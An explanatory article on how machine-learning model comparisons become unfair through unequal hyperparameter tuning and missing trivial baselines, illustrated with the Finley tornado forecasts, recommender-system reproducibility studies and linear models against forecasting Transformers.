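# Unfair model comparisons: untuned hyperparameters and missing simple baselines

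## What a model comparison needs in order to be fair

A machine-learning model is a program that learns from examples how to make predictions. Researchers usually argue for a new model by comparing its score on some task with the scores of other methods, called baselines. Beating a weak baseline, one that scores worse than it easily could, proves very little. A baseline can be weak because nobody adjusted its settings, somebody programmed it incorrectly, or better versions have appeared since.

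In *Use Proper Baselines!* (2018), the computer scientist Ehud Reiter described a fairly new PhD student whose algorithm did slightly better than the baseline in his first experiment and hugely better in all the rest. The first baseline was a published result. The student had implemented the others himself and had not tuned them, although he had carefully tuned his own algorithm. Researchers normally tune their own models before publishing results, so the small gain was probably the fairer measure of the student's algorithm.

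### Training, tuning and testing

Suppose a shop wants to predict its ice cream sales from the day's temperature by fitting a polynomial curve to past sales. The polynomial's degree limits how many bends the curve can have. Someone has to choose the degree before the computer can find the coefficients that bring the curve closest to the data. A setting that is chosen beforehand, rather than learned from the data, is called a hyperparameter. Neural networks have many hyperparameters, including the learning rate, which sets how large a correction the network makes at each step of training.

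The shop cannot choose the degree by comparing errors on the training set, the data used for fitting. A higher-degree curve can reproduce any lower-degree one by setting the extra coefficients to zero, so its training error is never worse and almost always a little better, even if the data are pure noise. The shop therefore needs to compare the degrees on a validation set, made up of past sales not used for fitting. *Training, Testing, and Evaluating Different Models*, a set of University of Edinburgh course notes, works through a similar example. The quadratic was not flexible enough to fit the data well, and the ninth-degree curve fitted the noise. The fifth degree had the lowest validation error, but everything from the fourth to the seventh did about as well, and someone choosing by hand might prefer the fourth because it is simpler.

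Tuning means trying several settings and keeping the one with the best validation score. A method's tuning budget is the number of settings tried for it, or the computation used to try them. The best of many settings wins partly by luck, so its validation score is too optimistic to report as the final score. The final score should come from a third set of data, the test set, which plays no part in any choice.

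In *On Hyperparameter Tuning on the Test Set*, Fregonara, Viering and van Gemert (2026) trained 36,000 models on five image, signal and language benchmarks to measure how much it matters when people break the rule against tuning on test data. In each run, they drew 30 random settings, then picked one winner by validation score and another by test score. Choosing by test score gave a detectable advantage with just three settings on four of the benchmarks, and with about fifteen on the fifth. The advantage was usually small next to other sources of noise, such as how the examples were split between sets. Tuning every model on the test data barely changed the rankings.

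Tuning models on test data makes their scores too high, but their ranking can still hold if every model was tuned that way. A model tuned on test data has an unfair advantage over one tuned on validation data because the two were treated differently. Leaving the competing model untuned is a much cruder form of unequal treatment. Fregonara and colleagues cite earlier work by Brigato and colleagues, who beat several specialised methods with a baseline after tuning just three of its ordinary settings: learning rate, batch size and weight decay (a penalty on large weights).

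### Three rivals for three questions

Equal tuning makes a contest fair without making it informative. What a win tells anybody depends on who lost.

The simplest baseline is the trivial predictor. *Automatic Construction of Strong Simple Baselines* (Ellington, Wang and colleagues, 2026) defines it as a predictor that returns a constant or applies a fixed rule with no fitted parameters. For classification, it can always predict the most common category. For a numerical target, it can predict the average of the training targets (a mean baseline), and for a time series, it can repeat the last observed value for every future step (a persistence forecast). The Python library scikit-learn includes a ready-made version, *sklearn.dummy.DummyClassifier*, which ignores the inputs. If a model cannot beat a trivial predictor on some measure, its result on that measure is no evidence that it has learned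 anything useful.

People were leaving out simple baselines long before machine learning. In 1884 John Finley of the US Army Signal Corps published results for 2,803 experimental tornado forecasts, of which 96.6% were correct. *The Finley Affair* (Murphy, 1996) recounts a reply by G. K. Gilbert, who pointed out that tornadoes had occurred on only 51 of the 2,803 occasions, so always forecasting "no tornado" would have been right 98.2% of the time.

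Finley's forecasts contained information, even though, as Gilbert objected, always forecasting "no tornado" would have been more accurate. Finley correctly forecast 28 of the 51 tornadoes, with 72 false alarms. Random guessing with the same number of tornado warnings would have caught about two, and always forecasting "no tornado" would have caught none. Accuracy was a poor measure of this difference. When a model loses to a trivial predictor, that is a reason to examine the measure as well as the model.

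Changing the measure does not always make a model beat a simple baseline, as a case from November 2026 suggests. Quintana and colleagues had proposed predicting whether a building's occupants would like it cooler, warmer or unchanged by grouping them with similar people. They reported that the better of these grouped models beat a general-purpose model trained on everybody, but they did not include a trivial predictor. Hirsch, Ceplak and colleagues repeated the work on one of the original datasets and on a new one in *Replication of Thermal Comfort Cohort Models* (2026). They found that always predicting the most common answer performed on par with the grouped models. On the original dataset, the general-purpose model used as the baseline had a median accuracy of 0.52 across participants, compared with 0.64 for the constant answer.

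One participant in that dataset answered "no change" 225 times out of 231. A model trained on this person alone was right 224 times (97.0%) but never identified a moment when the person wanted something different. Hirsch and colleagues also tried a measure that gives rare answers equal weight, and on it the grouped models scored below random draws from each person's own mix of answers. That measure is also flawed, because it counts a zero for any answer missing from a participant's data. The replication ran every model on default settings, so some tuning might have helped. Still, Quintana is a co-author of the replication, so it is hard to attribute the result to a rival's lack of goodwill.

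One level up is a simple baseline, which learns from the inputs but is much simpler than the proposed model. Examples are linear regression and nearest neighbours, which bases its prediction for a new case on what happened in the most similar old ones. Comparing the proposed model with a simple baseline shows whether the complexity was needed. A neural network that performs worse than linear regression may have learned a good deal and still not be worth using. The University of Edinburgh notes repeat some half-serious advice for people with a practical problem, which is to find a recent paper from a top conference and implement the baseline it used. Simple baselines also have hyperparameters, such as the number of neighbours to consult, which should be chosen as carefully as the proposed model's.

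Neither comparison shows that a field has advanced. That requires the new model to beat the best current method after that method has been tuned for the same data with comparable effort. Researchers want to make this claim in most papers, but it takes the most work to support because a method tuned for one dataset usually needs tuning again for the next. Ellington and colleagues also ask for ablations, in which researchers remove one component of a model at a time to see whether each part helps. Even when every part helps, the whole model can still be worse than linear regression.

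### Measuring skill

Raw scores hide how far a model has climbed above the trivial predictor. A rescaled score, called skill, brings this out:

skill = (model score − trivial score) / (reference score − trivial score)

The reference is the score that counts as full success for the purpose at hand, such as a perfect score or the score of a published model. Skill is 0 for a model that matches the trivial predictor, 1 for one that matches the reference, and negative for one that does worse than the trivial predictor. The formula also works for errors, where lower is better, because the numerator and denominator both change sign. Ellington and colleagues use the formula with a published deep-learning model as the reference and call the result "simple baseline strength".

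In an invented example, a camera system inspects 1,000 machine parts, of which 900 are sound and 100 are cracked, and classifies 920 correctly. Its accuracy is 92%, but calling every part sound would give 90%. Measured against a perfect reference, its skill is therefore (92 − 90) / (100 − 90) = 0.2, which means it achieved a fifth of the possible improvement over that baseline. The system could have reached 92% by catching 40 of the cracked parts and rejecting 20 sound ones, in which case it missed 60 cracked parts.

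The rescaling also magnifies uncertainty. With 1,000 test cases, an accuracy of 92% has a margin of error of roughly 1.7 percentage points either way. When we divide by the ten-point gap, the skill could be anywhere from about 0.03 to 0.37.

Two choices in the skill formula can change the verdict, so anyone quoting a skill has to state both. One is the trivial predictor used as the baseline. Against the constant answer "no tornado", with perfection as the reference, Finley's accuracy gives a skill of about −0.86. Against random guesses made in the same proportions as his own forecasts, the same forecasts and measure give a positive skill. CAWCR's *Finley (1884) Tornado Forecasts*, a teaching page from an Australian weather research centre, puts that figure at 36%. For a claim about accuracy, the fair baseline is the strongest trivial predictor available, which here is the constant one.

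The other choice is the reference model. It has to beat the trivial predictor for the ratio to mean anything, and it should do so by a clear margin. In the inspection example, a reference model with 90.5% accuracy would give the camera system a seemingly impressive skill of 4, but only because the calculation divides by the reference's half-point lead over the trivial predictor. A very low baseline inflates percentage gains in the same way. Hirsch and colleagues found "improvements" of around 3,500% for individual participants because the general-purpose model had scored close to zero for them.

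Readers from meteorology may be used to a different meaning of "reference". The World Meteorological Organization's page *WWRP/WGNE Joint Working Group on Forecast Verification Research* describes skill as accuracy relative to a reference forecast that is generally unskilled, such as chance, persistence or climatology (the long-run average). The Bureau of Meteorology's *Australian Water Information Dictionary* uses the formula above, with a perfect forecast as the upper end, but calls the lower end the "reference".

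### Two faults and the false conclusions they invite

Unequal tuning can make the effect of tuning look like an advantage of the method. Suppose somebody develops a rival to the camera system and runs it once on default settings, where it scores 91%. The camera system scores 92% after weeks of tuning, and its makers report twice the rival's skill. If the same weeks of tuning would have raised the rival's score to 94%, the reported order is wrong, even though every number in the report may be correct. The experiment compared a tuned method with an untuned one, but readers will naturally attribute the whole difference to the methods themselves.

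Leaving out a trivial predictor hides the possibility that no model learned anything useful. This can happen even if all the models had the same tuning budget and the winner really is the best of them. If they all score between 88% and 90% on the inspection task, the ranking only shows which model comes closest to the accuracy of calling every part sound.

Checking for one fault does not reveal the other. The camera system passes the trivial test at 92%, but the comparison with its rival is still worthless. A significance test doesn't reveal the faults either. It only checks whether a gap is larger than chance would produce, and the gap between a tuned model and an untuned one often is. Lin (2018), writing about search engines, complained that it was not difficult to find papers on neural ranking methods with statistically significant improvements over weak or inadequately tuned baselines.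 Reiter suspected established researchers in language processing of much the same, and thought they often got away with it because reviewers can hardly judge how well somebody tuned a baseline.

An outsider can catch a missing trivial predictor more easily than unequal tuning. A reader who knows that 900 of the 1,000 parts are sound can work out, without access to the model, that always answering "sound" would be 90% accurate. Reiter noticed a similar problem when he talked with the student. Some of the student's baselines were barely better than always choosing the most common answer, which made Reiter wonder whether they worked properly. Readers can't spot unequal tuning from the results in this way, and measuring its effect usually requires rerunning the baselines.

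## Recommender systems: how unequal tuning can make any model win

Some simple arithmetic shows how much of a disadvantage an untuned rival has. Suppose somebody tries settings of a model at random, and the scores roughly follow a bell curve with mean m and standard deviation s (their typical spread around the mean). The best of n tries then has an expected score of

expected best score = m + c(n) × s

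c(n) is the average maximum of n random draws from a normal distribution with mean 0 and standard deviation 1. It rises fastest over the first few tries, from 0 for one try to about 0.56 for two, 1.54 for 10, 2.04 for 30 and 2.51 for 100.

Suppose model A averages 80 points across its settings and model B averages 81, both with a standard deviation of 2. If A's inventor tries 30 settings and B gets one try, A's expected best score is about 84.1 and B's expected score is 81. A appears to win by about 3.1 points, but with 30 tries each, B would be expected to reach about 85.1 and win by 1. B needs only ten tries to match A's 30. Even two tries for A against one for B would put A very slightly ahead on average.

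This calculation assumes that the tries are independent, that scores follow a bell curve and that both models have the same spread. Real searches rarely meet these conditions. Many tuning programs use earlier results to choose each new setting, which usually works better than guessing. Scores also have a ceiling, so late tries may add less than the formula predicts. Many models fail outright at some settings, so a single careless try can do far worse than the bell curve suggests. Somebody who knows a method well starts searching among good settings, which amounts to a higher m.

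The calculation also treats the scores as exact, but some of their spread is noise. One source is randomly splitting the data into training and test sets. Wegmeth, Vente and colleagues found in *The Effect of Random Seeds for Data Splitting on Recommendation Accuracy* that 26 of the 39 full papers at a leading conference in 2022 used such a split. This kind of noise makes the winner's validation score too optimistic.

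If r is the share of the variance (the squared spread) that comes from real differences between settings, the expected real gain is r × c(n) × s. Suppose A's spread of 2 combines a real spread of 1.6 with noise of 1.2, so that r is 0.64. The winning setting still scores about 84.1 on the validation set, but its true score is only 82.6. A separate test set removes the 1.5 points that were luck, but it doesn't correct for the unequal tuning, so A still beats the untuned B by 1.6 points because A's settings really are better.

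### Seven models, each able to beat the others

Recommender systems choose which films, songs or products to show a person. Researchers often test them by hiding some of each person's past choices and checking whether the system ranks those items near the top of its list. Shehzad and Jannach (2023), in *Everyone's a Winner! On Hyperparameter Tuning of Recommendation Models*, used this task to see how much leaving some models untuned could distort a ranking of the models.

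They took seven recent neural models and three datasets: film ratings from MovieLens, music ratings from Amazon, and records of which Epinions members trusted each other. First they ran every model on settings picked arbitrarily from plausible ranges. Then they tuned every model on every dataset, with 10 to 50 rounds of search. The main measure was NDCG@10, which runs from 0 to 1 and is higher when a system places the hidden items high in its top ten.

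| NDCG@10 | MovieLens-1M | Amazon Digital Music | Epinions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Best tuned neural model | 0.300 | 0.056 | 0.149 |
| Worst tuned neural model | 0.100 | 0.008 | 0.031 |
| Best untuned neural model | 0.071 | 0.003 | 0.015 |
| Most popular items for everyone | 0.162 | 0.013 | 0.045 |
| EASE, a tuned linear model | 0.343 | 0.086 | 0.164 |

On all three datasets, the worst tuned model beat the best untuned one. The inventor of any of the seven models could therefore have reported a win over the other six by tuning only their own. The differences were much larger than in the example of A and B. Mult-VAE, for example, scored 0.006 on MovieLens with arbitrary settings and 0.294 after tuning, moving from last among the untuned models to second among the tuned ones.

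In the same table, a trivial predictor that shows everyone the most popular items beat every untuned model on every dataset, and some of the tuned models too. This is the kind of warning sign that made Reiter doubt the PhD student's baselines. Shehzad and Jannach suggest that the modest size of the datasets or their own limited search may explain the result, and they attach no importance to the order of the tuned models.

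EASE was not part of the main experiment, but it would have come first on all three datasets. It has only one hyperparameter that matters, and even with a random value it would have ranked around the middle of the tuned neural models. Its spread s in the formula is small, so it loses little performance when other researchers tune it carelessly. A model with many sensitive hyperparameters loses much more.

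### Are default settings any better?

Researchers more often run a rival model with the software's default settings than with arbitrary ones, and one could argue that the defaults should be sensible. Bagnall and Cawley (2017) tested this in *On the Use of Default Parameter Settings*, on 121 classification datasets rather than on recommendation data. They used the support vector machine in WEKA, a popular software package. This classifier separates categories with a boundary that is straight in its linear version and can curve in its RBF version.

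With WEKA's defaults, the linear version won on 101 datasets, tied on 8 and lost on 12. It led by an average of more than 12 percentage points. That result should look suspicious, because the RBF version can imitate the linear one with the right settings. Tuning raised the linear version's accuracy by an average of 1.8 points and the RBF version's by 16.5. The RBF version then won on 77 datasets and was 2.8 points more accurate on average.

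The RBF version was tuned more than the linear version, because it has two hyperparameters instead of one and a full grid gave it 625 combinations against 25. Bagnall and Cawley acknowledge this bias and say they only wanted to show how large the effect of tuning can be. The extra combinations may explain some of the final 2.8 points, but they can hardly explain a swing of nearly 15 points, given that the untuned RBF version had also lost to a basic nearest-neighbour method on 82 of the datasets.

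Better defaults would have avoided much of the trouble. WEKA set the two RBF hyperparameters to 1 and 0.01, whereas good values in the searches were around 256 and 0.25. Poor defaults can also make a good method look weak for years. Rotation forest, which combines many decision trees, had a default of ten trees. It ranked 15th in an earlier comparison of 179 classifiers, but in Bagnall and Cawley's tuned comparison it was significantly more accurate than the support vector machine and the better-known random forest.

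Published recommender papers seldom give enough detail to tell whether the baselines were neglected in this way. Shehzad and Jannach read 21 relevant papers from five 2022 conferences. Six gave no information about how the baselines were tuned, and four referred to software defaults or to values from the original papers. Only two reported the search ranges and final settings for every model and dataset. No repository with working code included the baselines or the tuning procedure. Shehzad and Jannach stress that poor reporting does not prove poor tuning, and admit that their own earlier papers had similar gaps.

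### Neural recommenders against neighbours

Rerunning the experiments gives firmer evidence. In *Are We Really Making Much Progress?*, Ferrari Dacrema, Cremonesi and Jannach (2019) tried to reproduce the results of 18 papers that proposed neural recommenders at leading conferences between 2015 and 2018. They could reproduce only seven with reasonable effort, using the original code and at least one of the original datasets. They then added simple baselines to each experiment, trying 35 settings for each one on each dataset.

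Most of these baselines are nearest-neighbour methods. One version recommends items similar to those a person has already chosen, counting two items as similar if the same people tend to choose both. Another finds people with similar histories and recommends what they chose. A third family uses random walks that start from a person, move to one of their items, then to someone else who chose that item, and then to one of that person's items. It ranks items by how often the walks end at them. One variant, RP3β, corrects for popularity so that the same few popular items don't dominate the recommendations.

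Six of the seven neural models often lost to these methods. The table gives an example or two for each model. Recall@50 is the share of the hidden items that appear in the top 50, and precision@10 is the share of the top ten that are correct.

| Neural model | Dataset and measure | Neural score | Best simple score |
|---|---|---|---|
| CMN | CiteULike-a, NDCG@10 | 0.694 | 0.735 (random walk) |
| MCRec | MovieLens-100k, precision@10 | 0.308 | 0.333 (similar items) |
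| CVAE | CiteULike-a, recall@50 | 0.077 | 0.184 (similar items and content) |
| CDL | CiteULike-a, recall@50 | 0.054 | 0.214 (similar content) |
| NeuMF | Pinterest, NDCG@10 | 0.554 | 0.565 (random walk) |
| NeuMF | MovieLens-1M, NDCG@10 | 0.437 | 0.399 (random walk) |
| SpectralCF | MovieLens-1M, recall@20 | 0.184 | 0.291 (random walk) |
| Mult-VAE | Netflix, recall@20 | 0.263 | 0.220 (random walk) |

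The margins by which simple methods won range from about 2% to nearly a factor of four. NeuMF lost narrowly on Pinterest and won clearly on MovieLens until the researchers added SLIM, a linear model, which scored 0.447. CDL scored far below the best simple method on short lists, though it did better on lists of more than 100 items in two of four dataset configurations. CVAE, a later neural model, consistently beat CDL, which was real progress but from a weak baseline.

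Some comparisons had faults besides poor tuning. The original CMN paper left out a trivial baseline, which recommends the most popular items to everyone. On a dataset from Epinions, CMN beat the nearest-neighbour methods, but this baseline scored 0.455 on NDCG@10 against CMN's 0.359. SpectralCF's success came from an odd split of the data. Its recall@20 was 50% higher than the best baseline's on the training and test sets that its inventors had published, but the popularity of items in that test set was very different from what random sampling would produce. When Ferrari Dacrema and colleagues made their own random splits and retuned the model, its recall@20 was slightly lower than the popularity baseline's.

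Mult-VAE was the exception. It beat the simple baselines by 10 to 20%, but its advantage over a tuned SLIM shrank to at most 5%. On the Netflix data, Mult-VAE had higher recall, but SLIM scored higher on some versions of NDCG.

The repaired comparison was not perfectly equal either. Ferrari Dacrema and colleagues gave every baseline 35 tries, but for every neural model except SpectralCF they kept the settings that its inventors had reported as best. This was reasonable, because the data and code were the same and the inventors had every reason to search hard. But nobody knows how many settings the inventors had tried, and Ferrari Dacrema and colleagues left retuning the neural models for later work. More tuning could plausibly change close results such as NeuMF's on Pinterest, but CDL's deficit is much harder to explain by a lack of tuning.

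*A Troubling Analysis of Reproducibility and Progress in Recommender Systems Research* (Ferrari Dacrema, Boglio and colleagues, 2019), a larger version of the study, covered 26 papers, of which 12 were reproducible. Nearest-neighbour and similar methods beat the neural model in eight of the 12 cases. With linear models and other older learning methods added to the comparison, only one neural model still clearly beat all the baselines, and only on one dataset.

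The larger study's training times also suggest one reason researchers skimp on tuning. NeuMF took four hours to train on MovieLens-1M, even with a graphics processor. SLIM took four minutes without one, and EASE took about 12 seconds. At those speeds, trying 30 settings would take five days for NeuMF and six minutes for EASE. A researcher who wants to use several neural models as baselines is strongly tempted to copy settings from earlier papers, even if those papers used different data.

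Some researchers fixed a hyperparameter at the same value for every model, apparently to be fair. This was often the embedding size, which is the number of values a model uses to describe each person or item. One of the 12 papers set it to 64 for all its baselines. Different models work best at different sizes, so a shared value can favour one of them, just as default settings can.

### Retuning the old methods

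Simple baselines take little compute to tune, but even experienced researchers can get them wrong. The clearest example is matrix factorization, a standard method since the 2000s. It gives every person and every item an embedding, which is a list of numbers. To predict how much a person will like a film, it takes the dot product of their embeddings, multiplying the two lists entry by entry and adding up the results. Most versions also add a correction for generous raters and popular films.

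Rendle, Zhang and Koren (2019), in *On the Difficulty of Evaluating Baselines*, reran this method on MovieLens 10M, a set of ten million film ratings. The usual measure is root mean square error (RMSE), roughly the typical size of a wrong prediction in stars, so lower is better. Over the previous five years, researchers had reported steady progress, from 0.7815 for a new method in 2013 to 0.7634 for the best one in 2017. They had also reported that Bayesian matrix factorization, a version of the method that averages over many plausible embeddings, did worse, at 0.8197.

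When set up carefully, the same Bayesian method had an error of 0.7633, level with the best of the new methods. Adding information about when people rated films and which films they had rated, as Netflix researchers had done about a decade earlier, reduced the error to 0.7485. This further gain was more than half as large as the total improvement reported from 2013 to 2017.

Rendle and colleagues needed few tries to get better results. For the ordinary, non-Bayesian version, they tested just eight combinations of learning rate and penalty strength, then trained embeddings of several sizes. The error fell to 0.7720, compared with 0.8256 and 0.803 in earlier papers for essentially the same method. They took the search ranges from settings that had worked in the Netflix Prize, a contest to improve the company's film recommendations that ran from 2006 to 2009 and was won by a team that included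 Koren. A comparison can therefore be unfair even when every method gets the same amount of tuning, if the person running it understands only one of the methods.

The Netflix Prize also shows how long it can take to learn to run a simple method well. The errors that different teams reported for plain matrix factorization fell from 0.9094 to 0.8985 on the same test ratings. The leading entry took a year, from 2007 to 2008, to improve by about that much. Rendle and colleagues argue that teams found good settings because the contest rewarded a low error however they achieved it. By contrast, a researcher who gets an excellent score from an old method has little to publish.

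Jannach, De Souza P. Moreira and Oldridge (2020) note in *Why Are Deep Learning Models Not Consistently Winning Recommender Systems Competitions Yet?* that neural methods win almost every comparison in the papers that propose them but win recommendation contests less consistently. One possible reason is that the rival models are better tuned in contests, although contests and papers also tend to use different tasks.

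### The dot product against the neural network

*Neural Collaborative Filtering* (He, Liao and colleagues, 2017) proposed replacing the dot product with a neural network that learns how to combine the two embeddings. The paper became very influential, and many later papers used its best model, NeuMF, as a baseline. The idea is appealing because a large enough neural network can approximate any continuous function, including the dot product, so it might seem that the change could only help.

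In *Neural Collaborative Filtering vs. Matrix Factorization Revisited*, Rendle, Krichene and colleagues (2020) reused the original data splits and test procedure but tuned plain matrix factorization on a validation set. They first searched a coarse grid of learning rates and other training settings, then refined the best region. They measured the hit rate, which is the share of people whose hidden item ranked in the top ten when mixed with 100 random ones. On MovieLens, matrix factorization reached 0.729, while NeuMF had reached 0.709 in Ferrari Dacrema and colleagues' rerun. On Pinterest the figures were 0.890 and 0.878. Matrix factorization also beat the scores in the original NeuMF paper at every embedding size but one, even though those scores were probably too high because the original authors had used the test data to decide when to stop training.

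The 2017 paper had included a baseline that was almost the same as matrix factorization, and it had done much worse. Careless tuning may be one reason, but Rendle and colleagues also found a flaw in the design. The baseline multiplied each term of the dot product by an extra learned weight. Training normally adds a penalty on large embeddings to stop the model from fitting noise. If training halves both embeddings and makes the extra weights four times as large, the predictions stay the same but the penalty on the embeddings falls to a quarter. Unless the weights are penalized too, the penalty does nothing useful at any strength, so tuning it would not have fixed the problem.

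They also tested the claim that a neural network can simply learn the dot product. They generated artificial ratings from known dot products plus noise, and trained networks to predict them. With enough data the networks got close, but the amount they needed rose quickly with the embedding size, so even a network that can represent a function may not learn it from the available data. With embeddings of 128 numbers and 128,000 users, the network's RMSE was still more than 0.02 worse than the dot product's. The scale was matched to the Netflix data, where 0.01 counts as a large difference.

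*Revisiting the Performance of iALS on Item Recommendation Benchmarks* (Rendle, Zhang and colleagues, 2021) retested iALS, an older and very fast way of training matrix factorization models, on four well-studied benchmarks where others had reported poor results for it. With proper tuning, iALS was highly competitive and beat every other method on at least half of the comparisons.

### What the retests leave open

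The new methods might also improve with more tuning. Rendle and colleagues said so in 2019, and the 2020 paper says the same about NeuMF. The retests remove the evidence that the new methods were better, but they therefore don't establish that the old ones are better in general. Someone could still retune NeuMF on a validation set, with the same care, to see whether the gap closes.

The theoretical case is also less one-sided than the scores. In *Rethinking Neural vs. Matrix-Factorization Collaborative Filtering*, Xu, Ruan and colleagues (2021) replied to the 2020 paper with a mathematical analysis. They found that very large networks and matrix factorization can express similar functions, and that which one generalises better depends on the setting, particularly on whether the system must handle users or items it did not see in training. The two benchmarks contain only users and items seen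 in training, so they cannot show which model generalises better to new ones.

The choice of dataset also affects which model wins. CDL and CVAE beat the simple methods on a very sparse dataset, with only one training interaction per person, so methods that use item descriptions may well be useful on such data. The 12 reproducible papers in the larger study by Ferrari Dacrema and colleagues used 18 different datasets, many ways of splitting the data, and list lengths from 1 to 300. With so many options, a researcher can usually find a combination on which a new model wins. The range of options also makes it hard to rule out that a model that lost in a retest would be useful somewhere else.

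Accuracy is only one aim of a recommender system. In *Reenvisioning the comparison between Neural Collaborative Filtering and Matrix Factorization*, Anelli, Bellogín and colleagues (2021) set out to compare the two approaches on several dimensions of quality. The dot product also has an advantage in speed. Existing search algorithms can find the items with the highest dot products among millions in a few milliseconds, and Rendle and colleagues knew of no equivalent for a neural network that scores each user-item pair.

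These findings are not a case against neural networks in general, as both research groups point out. Rendle and colleagues add that many of the strongest neural networks for language and images use a dot product in their final layer.

### Has practice improved?

In *A Worrying Reproducibility Study of Intent-Aware Recommendation Models* (2025), Shehzad, Ferrari Dacrema and Jannach examined models designed to infer what a person is trying to do at the moment, such as browse for ideas or compare prices. They could run the code from only five of 13 papers in top outlets, or 38%, compared with 39% in the first study in 2019. Each of the five models performed worse than at least one tuned traditional method.

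DGCF, one of the five, is an example of a model whose published settings understate its performance. Its reported recall@20 on the Gowalla dataset was 0.179, but the published code and settings gave only 0.133. Better settings from another research group raised the score to 0.173, so the original claim was roughly right, though still below the 0.183 of RP3β, the random-walk method. Anyone who used the published code as a baseline without tuning it would have had to beat only 0.133 instead of 0.173.

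Another of the models, KGIN, came with a dataset in which the training and test data overlapped for 17,290 of 23,566 users. KGIN's inventors had also set the embedding size to 64 for every model "for a fair comparison". After Shehzad and colleagues repaired the data, several simple baselines beat KGIN on that dataset too.

These results are weaker evidence about current habits than their date suggests. DGCF appeared in 2020 and KGIN in 2021, which left little time to respond to the first critiques. But there is little sign that habits have changed since. Berling and Svahn (2025) still describe tuning in the field as often underreported or inconsistently applied.

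The amount of checking has clearly grown. The main recommender conference, RecSys, opened a separate track for reproducibility papers in 2020. Said and Bellogín (2026), in *Reproducibility in Recommender Systems*, counted 51 papers in the track through 2025, with two in the first year and 22 in the last. They conclude that this work has improved transparency and documentation but has done little to widen the range of methods, since the papers mostly rely on the same few datasets, algorithms and test procedures. For 2026 the organisers narrowed the track to reproducibility studies and shared resources, and asked for fuller records of the hardware and software used. Those rules don't apply to the much larger number of researchers who propose new models elsewhere at the conference.

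## Time-series forecasting: complex models against repeating the last value

A forecasting model can lose to a trivial predictor even after careful tuning, because some series contain almost no information about their future beyond the latest value. Anyone who forecasts exchange rates or share prices therefore needs to compare the model with a persistence forecast, which repeats the latest value for every future step.

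### Why the last value can be unbeatable

The clearest case is a random walk, a series that moves up or down at each step by an amount that averages zero whatever happened before. If the latest value is x, the value h steps later is x + S, where S is the sum of the h moves. Suppose somebody forecasts f. The expected squared error is

E[(x + S − f)²] = (x − f)² + 2(x − f)E[S] + E[S²] = (x − f)² + E[S²]

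The middle term disappears because S averages zero. E[S²] doesn't depend on the forecast, so no model can reduce it. That leaves (x − f)², which is zero only when f = x. Repeating the last value is therefore the best forecast at every horizon, and a more complex model can at most match it.

The moves need not be independent or equal in size. *Forecast collapse of transformer-based models under squared loss in financial time series* (Andreoletti, 2026) proves the result for any series whose expected next value, given its past, is its present value. Prices can go through calm and turbulent periods, as they do in practice, without helping a forecaster predict their direction.

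Exchange rates come close to this condition because people trade on forecasts. If traders could tell that the euro would cost more tomorrow, they would buy euros today, and their buying would push up today's price until the predictable gain was gone. The argument doesn't hold perfectly, and Andreoletti notes that statistical tests often reject an exact random walk. But the predictable part of price changes is weak and unstable, and noise mostly hides it when researchers test their forecasts on new data.

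### Scaling an error by a naive forecast

A forecasting error is hard to interpret on its own, because an error of 10 may be excellent for one series and dreadful for another. The mean absolute scaled error (MASE) deals with this by dividing a model's error by that of a naive forecast:

MASE = (mean absolute error of the model's forecasts) / (mean absolute error of one-step persistence forecasts on the training data)

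Suppose a shop sold 100, 120, 110, 130 and 120 ice creams on five training days. Using each day's sales as the forecast for the next day would have missed by 20, 10, 20 and 10, an average of 15. A model forecasts 130, 130 and 135 for the next three days, and the shop sells 140, 130 and 150. The model misses by 10, 0 and 15, an average of 8.3, so its MASE is 8.3 / 15 = 0.56.

Persistence can score above 1 on MASE when forecasting several steps ahead, because the denominator is an error for one step ahead and forecasting further ahead is usually harder. If the shop had repeated its last training value of 120 for all three days, it would have missed by 20, 10 and 30, which gives a MASE of 1.33. A model with a MASE of 1.2 would have beaten persistence on those days despite scoring above 1. Anyone reporting MASE over long horizons should therefore also report the MASE of the persistence forecast.

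Researchers in long-term forecasting mostly report unscaled squared and absolute errors. In *Are We Winning the Wrong Game?*, Phungtua-eng and Yamamoto (2026) trace the standard test procedure to Informer, a 2021 model tested on fixed datasets and horizons. Later researchers ranked their models on the same tests by ever smaller differences. Phungtua-eng and Yamamoto ask what has improved when a squared error falls by 0.003, and they recommend scaled errors such as MASE as part of a broader evaluation.

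### Five Transformers against one linear layer

Informer is a Transformer, a type of neural network that compares every element of its input with every other. Transformers had been very successful with language, and by 2022 several research groups had adapted them to forecasting. In *Are Transformers Effective for Time Series Forecasting?* (2022), Zeng, Chen and colleagues suspected that weak baselines explained much of the reported progress.

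The forecasting Transformers predicted all the future steps at once. The other methods in those papers predicted one step, treated the prediction as real data, predicted the next step from it, and so on, which let their errors build up. Zeng and colleagues therefore built about the simplest model that also predicts every step at once:

forecasts = W × past values

The linear model uses a table of weights with one row for each future step and one column for each past step, so each forecast is a weighted sum of past values. It uses the same weights for every series in a dataset. Two variants make small adjustments to this model. DLinear splits the past values into a moving average and a remainder, and learns separate weights for each. NLinear subtracts the last value from the inputs and adds it back to the forecasts.

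The nine datasets cover electricity use by 321 customers, traffic on San Francisco freeways, German weather, the exchange rates of eight countries, flu-like illness in the United States (ILI), and four sets of readings from electrical transformers (ETT). The five Transformer neural networks were FEDformer, Autoformer, Informer, Pyraformer and LogTrans. Zeng and colleagues also included persistence, which they call "Repeat". The table gives the mean squared error at the shortest horizon, which is 24 weeks for ILI and 96 steps for the other datasets.

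| Dataset | Best linear model | Best Transformer | Repeat |
|---|---|---|---|
| Electricity | 0.140 | 0.193 | 1.588 |
| Exchange-Rate | 0.081 | 0.148 | 0.081 |
| Traffic | 0.410 | 0.587 | 2.723 |
| Weather | 0.176 | 0.217 | 0.259 |
| ILI | 1.683 | 3.228 | 6.587 |
| ETTh1 | 0.374 | 0.376 | 1.295 |
| ETTh2 | 0.277 | 0.346 | 0.432 |
| ETTm1 | 0.299 | 0.379 | 1.214 |
| ETTm2 | 0.167 | 0.203 | 0.266 |

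A linear model had the lowest error on every dataset, although it tied with Repeat on Exchange-Rate and barely beat FEDformer on ETTh1. The linear models also had the lowest error at the three longer horizons. They were far smaller as well. In a 720-step test on the electricity data, DLinear had about 140,000 weights and FEDformer had more than 20 million.

On Exchange-Rate, all five Transformers had higher errors than Repeat. The best of them, FEDformer, had an error of 0.148 against Repeat's 0.081. That is a skill score of −0.83, on a scale where 0 matches Repeat and 1 is a perfect forecast. Informer, whose paper won a best-paper award at a leading AI conference, had an error of 0.847, more than ten times Repeat's. It also had higher errors than Repeat on Weather, ETTh2 and ETTm2 at this horizon.

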